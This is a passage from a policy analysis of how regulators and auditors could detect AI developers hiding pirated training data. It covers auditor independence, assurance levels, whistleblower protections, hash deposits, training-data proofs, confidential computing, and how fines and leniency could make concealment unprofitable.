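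| The federal FRONTIER Act | Make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, as the plants did in Gujarat. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, Fathom wants certification to create a legal presumption that the developer took extra care. A claimant could still prove otherwise, but the presumption could give developers more reason to shop for a lenient certifier.

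Supporters can reply that an IVO doesn't set its own pass mark. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a company builds the system, a separate body tests it, and the government sets the standard. A lenient IVO would risk its licence, and a specialist competing for business can update its tests faster than a legislature can. These are reasonable arguments for using private experts. But Gujarat's auditors still falsified readings even though they could lose their certificates, so the threat of losing a licence probably won't deter an IVO from leniency unless someone regularly repeats its work.

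AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. But insurers may not be ready. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they lack the data on past losses they need to set prices, and recommends licensing IVOs as part of the solution. Insurance also works better for accidents than for concealment. An insurer wants to know whether a developer used pirated books before selling it a policy. Once it has sold a policy that covers copyright claims, however, both the insurer and the developer save money if authors can't trace their books. Insurers should therefore refuse to cover losses a developer has deliberately hidden, and a regulator shouldn't rely on insurers to uncover old wrongdoing.

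IVOs might not examine training records. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes verification as an "independent crash test" of the product. A crash test shows how a car behaves in a collision but not whether its maker stole the design. Lawmakers who want IVOs to check provenance or lineage would need to make that a required outcome.

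### How much each audit level can say about deception

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. They designed the levels for claims about safety and security, but the same limits on confidence apply to claims about training data.

| Level | Typical audit | What it can say about a developer that may deceive | Rough cost |
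|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, with black-box access and a few internal documents | Almost nothing, because the auditor mostly takes the developer's word | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with staff interviews, sample logs and some training data | It can expose cherry-picked results and broken policies, but it assumes no active deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with the weights, the training data and a detailed account of computing use | It can find most concealment, but not sophisticated schemes that corrupt the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
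| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | It can find deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs, unless the method is entirely new | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the top two levels might be possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, but a developer with a lot to hide could pass an audit at either level.

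Brundage and colleagues require funding from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. At lower levels, a developer can pay the auditor directly, so the audits that are easiest to deceive also have the weakest protection against leniency. They want the field to move away from direct payment and list alternatives such as a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or payment by insurers. A levy could be very small, since 0.01% of a developer's $20 billion annual turnover would raise $2 million a year, enough for an AAL-2 audit.

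AVERI, the main organisation behind the paper, takes money from Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). Both funders have an interest in wider use of audits. This makes the paper's warnings about what audits miss more believable, because those warnings make the cheaper audits harder to sell.

An auditor can sometimes catch a lie without AAL-4, because the levels describe confidence in a company as a whole and a single claim can be much easier to check. If a developer says it never held a certain pirated file, an auditor on a three-week visit can disprove the claim by finding the file's hash in a backup, although finding no trace of the file in that time would prove very little.

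### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The administration is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

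The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

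Each company selects its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the Accord does leave these points out, so a company could hire the firm that designed its controls and still meet the deadline.

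The published commitments also set no minimum for what the auditor may see and no date for finishing the work. The contracts, fees and rules on publishing results don't appear to be public. The deadlines also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has written its own standards, which the auditor is supposed to check.

The Accord concerns safety controls, so an auditor could meet all its requirements without opening any training files. If a developer cites its Accord audit as evidence about its data, readers should ask for the scope of the audit contract. If the contract covers only tests for dangerous capabilities, a favourable report is not evidence of where the developer got the books.

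### What insiders can reveal

A developer can strip the identifiers from its model, filter the outputs and delete the download logs, but its staff will remember what they did. An insider can tell an auditor that a record exists, what staff call it and who asked to have it deleted. In the New York Times case, an employee could have explained Project Giraffe to the publishers in one conversation, long before they got sworn testimony about it.

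The more people know about a hidden dataset, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 30 employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If only five know, it falls to 23%. A dishonest developer therefore has reason to restrict knowledge of the dataset, which makes it harder for its engineers to work with the data. Encouraging staff to come forward also makes a report more likely. If each of the five had a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would rise to 41%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

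Employees who speak out risk losing their jobs and valuable shares, and may struggle to find work at another AI company. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in some exit documents to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never carried out the threat.

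### Protected channels in Europe and California

The EU AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. Staff and others who work with a model provider can report a suspected breach of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An anonymous letter doesn't allow follow-up questions, and a first report often leaves out the file name or date an auditor needs. A tip can also help the Office write a much narrower request for information.

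Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers current employees, former employees and contractors. If a whistleblower is fired after reporting a breach, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. An engineer in San Francisco can also report a breach, but probably couldn't rely on European employment law after being fired in California.

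California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a narrower group: employees responsible for managing critical safety risks. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law's safety rules to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the whistleblower every month.

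SB 53 may not protect an engineer who knows that a training set came from a pirate library, because the engineer might not work on safety risks and copying books doesn't endanger lives. California's older general whistleblower law fits better because it protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. US trade secret law also gives people immunity for confidentially showing documents to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but not for posting the same files online.

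An auditor who isn't a government official should find out which of these laws covers a conversation before inviting staff to talk. The audit contract can fill some of the gaps. It should let employees speak to the auditor without a manager present, stop the developer from asking who said what, and override any confidentiality agreement that would prevent an honest answer.

### Do rewards work?

The IRS pays whistleblowers for information. In large cases, a whistleblower receives 15–30% of what the IRS collects as a result. Between 2007 and 2024, the IRS collected more than $7 billion from such information and paid out more than $1 billion. It might have collected some of that tax anyway, so the true gain may be smaller. Most claims earn nothing, and the IRS can take a decade or more to pay those that succeed.

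The best-known award went to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who told the authorities how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. Birkenfeld went to prison for his own part in the scheme and later received $104 million.

Rewards may bring more insiders forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) compared large US corporate frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, with those in industries where they usually can't. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in the other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

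Insiders who report through the AI Office's tool or under SB 53 get no reward. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for employees who reveal hidden computing use, but only as part of an AAL-4 audit. Bounties would be useful at lower levels too, where audits can't detect concealment but a tip might. A 15% share of a $600 million fine would be $90 million, enough to make up for most lost careers. But a share is worth nothing if the regulator collects nothing, so it would do little for an insider at a start-up with no money.

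### False and self-interested reports

Rewards may attract people who exaggerate, hold a grudge or want to help a competitor. An employee might also let a violation grow to get a larger reward. Regulators can discourage this by reducing the reward when someone delays reporting unreasonably, as the US securities regulator can.

A report can be true even if the person making it has bad motives. Birkenfeld had helped clients evade tax and stood to make a fortune, but the accounts were real. EU law protects whistleblowers who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, whatever their motives, and requires member states to penalize people who knowingly report falsehoods. When rewards come only from money the authorities collect, a made-up report normally earns nothing.

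Auditors should treat an insider's report as a lead and test it against records. Suppose an office receives 200 reports and only 20 are true. If a quick check for details such as file names and dates passes 80% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, 16 true reports and nine false ones remain. The office then has 25 reports to investigate instead of 200, but because nine of them are false, it would still be wrong to accuse a developer based on one report alone.

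An auditor who checks an insider's report must not expose the insider. If the insider says that a manager deleted a dataset on 3 March, asking for that day's deletion ticket may reveal the source to the developer. The auditor can instead ask for every deletion ticket from January to June. The developer should then have a chance to explain what the auditor finds, since an employee who saw one deletion may not know that the company kept a sealed copy elsewhere.

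### A checklist for judging an auditor's independence

Someone relying on an audit should settle the first three questions below before the rest, because certifying and rotating auditors did little good in Gujarat while the plants chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues propose many of these safeguards. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, recommends others for the bodies that oversee auditors, including public registers, peer review and published disciplinary decisions.

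| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | A regulator or random assignment | The developer interviewed several firms and kept the mildest |
| Who pays? | A levy or central fund, with a fee fixed in advance | The fee or the next contract depends on the findings |
| Who repeats the work? | An overseer rechecks part of every audit without warning | Nobody outside the audit firm sees the evidence |
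| How much does the auditor depend on this client? | A small share of its income; in other fields, 10–15% is a common warning level | The client could put the firm out of business by leaving |
| Do the auditors have other ties? | No shares held by the lead auditor, and a waiting period for recent employees | The firm designed the controls it is checking |
| Who decides what to examine? | The auditor can widen the scope and choose its own samples | The developer approves every question |
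| Can staff speak freely? | Private interviews and a protected reporting channel | A manager or company lawyer attends every interview |
| Who controls the report? | The developer can correct facts, and the report records any disagreement | The developer can delay it or remove findings |
| What happens to a bad auditor? | A public register, and an overseer that has actually disciplined firms | A certificate that nobody has ever lost |

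## Setting record duties and penalties so that concealment does not pay

Even an independent auditor can't examine records that a developer has rewritten or destroyed. Concealment pays when its cost plus the expected fine is less than the liability it avoids. Lawmakers can make it less likely by making it less effective, raising the fine, or reducing what a developer owes if it is open.

### Depositing a fingerprint of the records

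A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one comma in the file of a 500-page book produces a completely different hash. A common type, SHA-256, is always 64 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the book from its hash, or to find two different files with the same hash.

A developer could list every file in its training data, with its source and licence, and deposit a hash of that list with a regulator before training starts. It could later deposit a hash of each checkpoint. Each hash is a string of 64 characters from which the regulator learns nothing about the data. If a dispute arises three years later, the developer hands over the list and the auditor hashes it. If the result differs from the deposited hash, the developer has changed the list.

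If the developer hashed the whole list at once, it would have to reveal the whole list to prove that any one document was on it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. It can then prove that a document is one of a billion on the list by revealing only that document and about 30 hashes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a deposit of this kind that also covers the data's sources, the code that prepared it and the rules for choosing it.

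Deposits make hiding less effective because a developer can't edit its records once a lawsuit looks likely. It would have to falsify the list before training, without knowing what anyone will ask about later. But a hash can't show that a list is true, so a developer could leave a pirated library off the list and deposit the hash of the false list. Nobody can recover a deleted file from its hash, so the law must also require developers to keep the files.

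In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a way to find data missing from the list. Devices on a data centre's cables would hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

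### Proving which data trained the model

A deposited list shows what a developer said it would train on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a way to check whether it did:

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a random number of its choice, and hashes the result. This produces a seed, a number that controls the random choices in training.
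2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The developer trains the model, saves regular checkpoints, and gives the auditor the data, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and checks that the starting weights and data order match it.
5. The auditor tests a sample of the data on the checkpoints. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades, so each portion of data should show up most strongly at the next checkpoint.
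6. The auditor looks for suspicious jumps in the weights, repeats the training between those checkpoints, and compares the results.

The seed stops a developer from training on one dataset and then finding a more respectable one that would have produced the same weights. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, which reorders the whole dataset. If the auditor samples 1% of the data, the checks in steps 4 and 5 take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Repeating part of the training takes additional compute.

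The researchers tried this on a small GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They caught records stitched together from two training runs, invented checkpoints, and false claims to have used data that the developer had skipped. They also caught a developer that secretly added 5% more data, taken from GitHub, between two checkpoints. The extra data made the weights jump, and repeating the training confirmed the discrepancy.

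A single novel would be much harder to find. The model trained on about 490 million tokens between checkpoints, so a novel of 130,000 tokens would add less than 0.03% to that total. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations because it misses small additions. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because that data doesn't exist before training starts. The auditor also has to see all the data and weights.

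*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed proving that a model had not used certain data as an unsolved problem. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have since built a system that can check this for models of up to 2 billion parameters. It records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a hash of the data used, and links each record to the previous one so that altering a record later breaks the chain. It also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. In their main test on a 2-billion-parameter model, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

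Random replays are more likely to catch a developer that hides many pirated books than one that hides a single book. If a replay always exposes a false update, checking 1% of updates has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 300 of them, but only a 1% chance if it falsified one. Each update in the GPT-2 experiment used about half a million tokens, enough to hold a whole novel, so a developer could hide one novel by falsifying a single update. Half a million novels would fill about 130,000 updates, and a developer that hid them would almost certainly be caught.

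The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machines. They assume the developer can't alter or imitate this program, but a large AI company has engineers who could try. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show whether the developer bought a book or pirated it, so an auditor still needs the invoice or the download log.

### Auditing data while keeping it secret

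The simplest confidential audit takes place in a secure room. Futurism reports that lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay could inspect OpenAI's training data only on a computer with no internet access at the company's San Francisco headquarters. They couldn't bring in electronic devices or copy the data, but they might be allowed to take notes. This kind of audit needs no new technology, and a person can follow up on anything odd. But visitors see only what the developer has loaded onto the computer. A deposited hash would let them check that this data matches the original list.

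Trusted hardware can let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the model or the developer seeing the tests. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hides data from the machine's owner even while processing it. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the tests, and the hardware signs a statement of what it ran and the result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tested a small Llama model. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip.

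Protected mode slows newer chips much less than older ones. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that Nvidia's protected mode reduced speed by about 1–3% when a well-configured model answered questions, and by 10–13% when eight chips trained one. Poor configurations slowed answers by 30–40%. They work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection can be broken. An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack some enclaves.

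Some developers have tried such audits. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. The test used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later trial with Google DeepMind that used secret test questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons. Both trials tested models' answers, so they don't show how well the method would work for searching training data.

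A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Anyone can check the proof quickly without trusting a chip maker, but producing it can take a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps at that rate would take one chip one and a half to three days. If the same ratio applied to full training, a $5 million run would cost about $5 billion to prove.

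Proofs about a model's answers take less computation. One system in Xia and colleagues' review generates proofs for the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single chip. An auditor could use such proofs to check that customers are getting the audited model.

An auditor can also ask a developer to prove how well its model predicts particular passages. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the passages. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations take 131 seconds for 512 tokens. At that rate, an author could compare one suspect passage with 99 controls in under four hours, without the developer revealing its weights. This would replace some of the evidence that auditors lose when a commercial system hides its token probabilities, but it wouldn't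 prove which data the developer used.

A system called ZkAudit would give authors more direct answers. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced the weights. Auditors can then query the hidden data, for example to check whether it contains a certain book. But the developer must first prove the training, which is the expensive part.

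For now, secure rooms and enclaves are more practical for large training sets. They make concealment easier to detect and give developers less reason to refuse an audit on grounds of secrecy.

### Making the fine larger than the gain

In the earlier example, a developer spends $20 million on concealment and reduces its expected liability by $600 million, for a net gain of $580 million. To remove that gain, the fine must exceed $1.16 billion if the authorities prove concealment half the time, or $2.32 billion if they prove it a quarter of the time.

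A cap tied to turnover can easily fall short of these amounts. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, $1.16 billion is 5.8%, and for one with $2 billion it is 58%. The usual ceiling in the EU is 3%, and the European Commission's *Article 101* applies it both to breaking the rules and to giving the Commission misleading information. So a developer that already expects the maximum fine for a breach may risk little more by lying about it. The article doesn't specify whether the Commission could impose a separate fine for the lie.

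Lawmakers could instead set the maximum fine for deliberate concealment at three times the expected liability avoided, if that is higher than the turnover cap. In the example, this would be $1.8 billion, or 9% of turnover. EU competition law already allows fines of up to 10%. The regulator would have to estimate the liability avoided, and could use presumptive assessment where records are missing.

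A fine cannot collect more money than a company has. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. A start-up with large investments and little revenue may fear losing that access more than a fine.

A developer may also escape a fine by hiding evidence until the deadline for imposing one has passed. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year deadline, up to a limit of ten years. The draft covers certain AI systems, such as those built into very large platforms, but not fines on model makers under Article 101. For hidden records, a better rule would start the five-year period only when the regulator could reasonably have discovered the concealment.

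Larger fines also make a regulator's mistakes more costly for honest developers. Suppose a regulator wrongly finds concealment in 5% of cases where an honest developer has lost records. Such a developer faces an expected penalty of $30 million if the fine is $600 million, and $90 million if the fine is $1.8 billion. Honest developers might respond by keeping everything, including personal data they ought to delete.

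Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines for negligence as well as intent, although the Commission must consider how serious a breach was when it sets the fine. A clearer rule would set a modest fine for careless record-keeping and reserve the largest fines for proven intent. But because intent is hard to prove, some developers that hid records would pay only the modest fine.

A duty to report lost records promptly would help distinguish accidents from concealment. A developer that reports a failed disk within 30 days, before anyone has asked for the data, could pay a small fine or none. One that reports the failure only after receiving a demand for the data would have to explain the delay.

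### Reducing liability for developers that come forward

Competition authorities can waive the entire fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and may reduce the fines of members that confess later. In 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers about €2.9 billion for running a cartel. A fifth member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

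There is good evidence that leniency for companies that confess exposes cartels. The US scheme attracted roughly one application a year until 1993, when the government made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began. Applications then rose to about one a month. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), which covers 20 years of US cases, found that discoveries rose after the change and later fell below their previous level, as one would expect if more cartels were exposed and fewer formed. The evidence on prevention is indirect because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

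Cartel members race to confess because another member might confess first. A developer that downloaded pirated books by itself has no such rival. But if a developer used a data vendor or contractor, the law could offer them immunity for reporting the piracy first, which would give the developer a reason to confess before they did.

Leniency also has limits when a company would owe most of the money to private claimants. MAN's immunity from a fine didn't stop truck buyers from suing it for damages. Leniency applications fell in many countries after about 2015, and competition lawyers often blame the growth of such lawsuits. An AI developer may owe authors much more than it would owe a regulator, so relief from fines alone might not persuade it to come forward.

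Kierans and colleagues suggest a broader form of relief, based on the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law caps what nuclear companies owe after an accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry. AI developers could get similar protection if a federal body certified their safety practices and documentation. This would give them a reason to keep good records, but victims or taxpayers might have to bear losses above the cap. A cap also suits accidents better than copyright infringement, because a developer chooses which books to copy.

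Authors could fairly object that such relief would excuse infringement and reduce their compensation to reward a developer's honesty. US cartel law offers a partial answer. Since 2004, a company that wins leniency can owe its victims only their actual losses, instead of three times that amount, if it helps them with their case. A copyright version could reduce the extra damages for deliberate copying while still compensating authors. Half of what Anthropic paid per book would be about $1,550, still roughly twice the usual statutory minimum.

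Whether authors would gain depends on what share of developers would otherwise hide what they did, and nobody knows that share. Suppose disclosure raises the chance of being traced to 90% and halves the $1.5 billion liability. Authors could then expect $675 million from each developer. Without relief, they could expect $900 million from a developer that kept honest records and $300 million from one that concealed them. If relief persuaded every developer to disclose, authors would gain only if more than 37.5% of developers would otherwise have concealed their records.

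Relief could also encourage new copying if developers expected a discount later. It should therefore cover only copying done before the law was announced and disclosed by the developer by a fixed date.

### The example with each instrument

The original example gives a developer a 60% chance of being traced if it keeps honest records and a 20% chance if it conceals them. Suppose that hash deposits and confidential audits each add 10 percentage points to the 20% chance, that the larger fine is $1.8 billion, and that relief works as described above. The table shows how often the authorities must prove concealment to make it unprofitable.

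| Instrument | What it changes | With this instrument alone | With the other three but not this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash deposits | Concealment works less well | 72% | 11% |
| Confidential audits | Concealment works less well | 72% | 11% |
| Larger fine | Proven concealment costs more | 32% | 9% |
| Relief for disclosure | Openness costs less | 59% | 16% |

The figure is 97% with none of the measures and 3% with all four. The larger fine lowers it most when used alone, but removing relief from the full set raises it most. The inputs are guesses, so this ranking could change, but the table does show why a regulator might combine several modest measures.

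The table overstates the benefit of a larger fine, because a developer facing one may spend more on hiding. It also understates the benefit of deposits and audits, which lower the rate at which authorities must prove concealment and also make them more likely to prove it. A regulator should therefore introduce deposits and audits before relying on very large fines.

### What honest developers would pay

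New record duties could burden small developers most, because tracing a dataset's licences can take as much work at a company of ten people as at one of ten thousand. Hashing the data takes little time. A computer working at one gigabyte a second could hash a training set of 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 24 terabytes, in about seven hours. Storing the set would cost around $500 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Stronger proofs cost more and could add 19%, or $190,000, to the cost of a $1 million training run.

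The law could require small developers only to keep their files and deposit hashes, and require training proofs only from the largest. It should count related companies together so that a large developer cannot split itself up to qualify as small. Organizations that publish datasets could also deposit a hash and a source list for each version. A small laboratory that used a version unchanged could then cite that deposit instead of tracing billions of pages again, although the laboratory would inherit any errors in the list. Many open developers already publish most of what a regulator would ask for, so the duties should add little to their work.

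Developers also worry about leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments increasingly treat protecting their weights as a matter of national security. But a hash reveals almost nothing, and auditors can do the rest of the work on the developer's premises or in an enclave. A badly designed deposit could still leak information. If a developer published a separate hash for every file, a rival could hash a well-known book and look for a match. Adding a secret random string to each file before hashing it prevents this.

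Some leaks would still be possible, since an auditor may later work for a competitor and remember what the data looked like. A waiting period before auditors can join a competitor would reduce that risk. Under the draft EU rules that Rijo describes, a company under investigation could see the Commission's evidence only through outside advisers, which would help protect any rivals' secrets in the file.

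The most serious objection is that disclosure exposes honest developers to lawsuits while rivals that stay silent avoid them. In the example, disclosure raises the chance of being traced from 60% to 90%, which adds $450 million to the developer's expected liability. Reducing its liability by a third would cancel that increase, and halving it would leave the developer $225 million better off than if it had kept honest records without disclosing.

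The relief should also cover developers that published their sources before the law took effect. Otherwise a developer that was always open could pay more than one that hid its records for years and then confessed. Regulators can help by first investigating developers that have published nothing.
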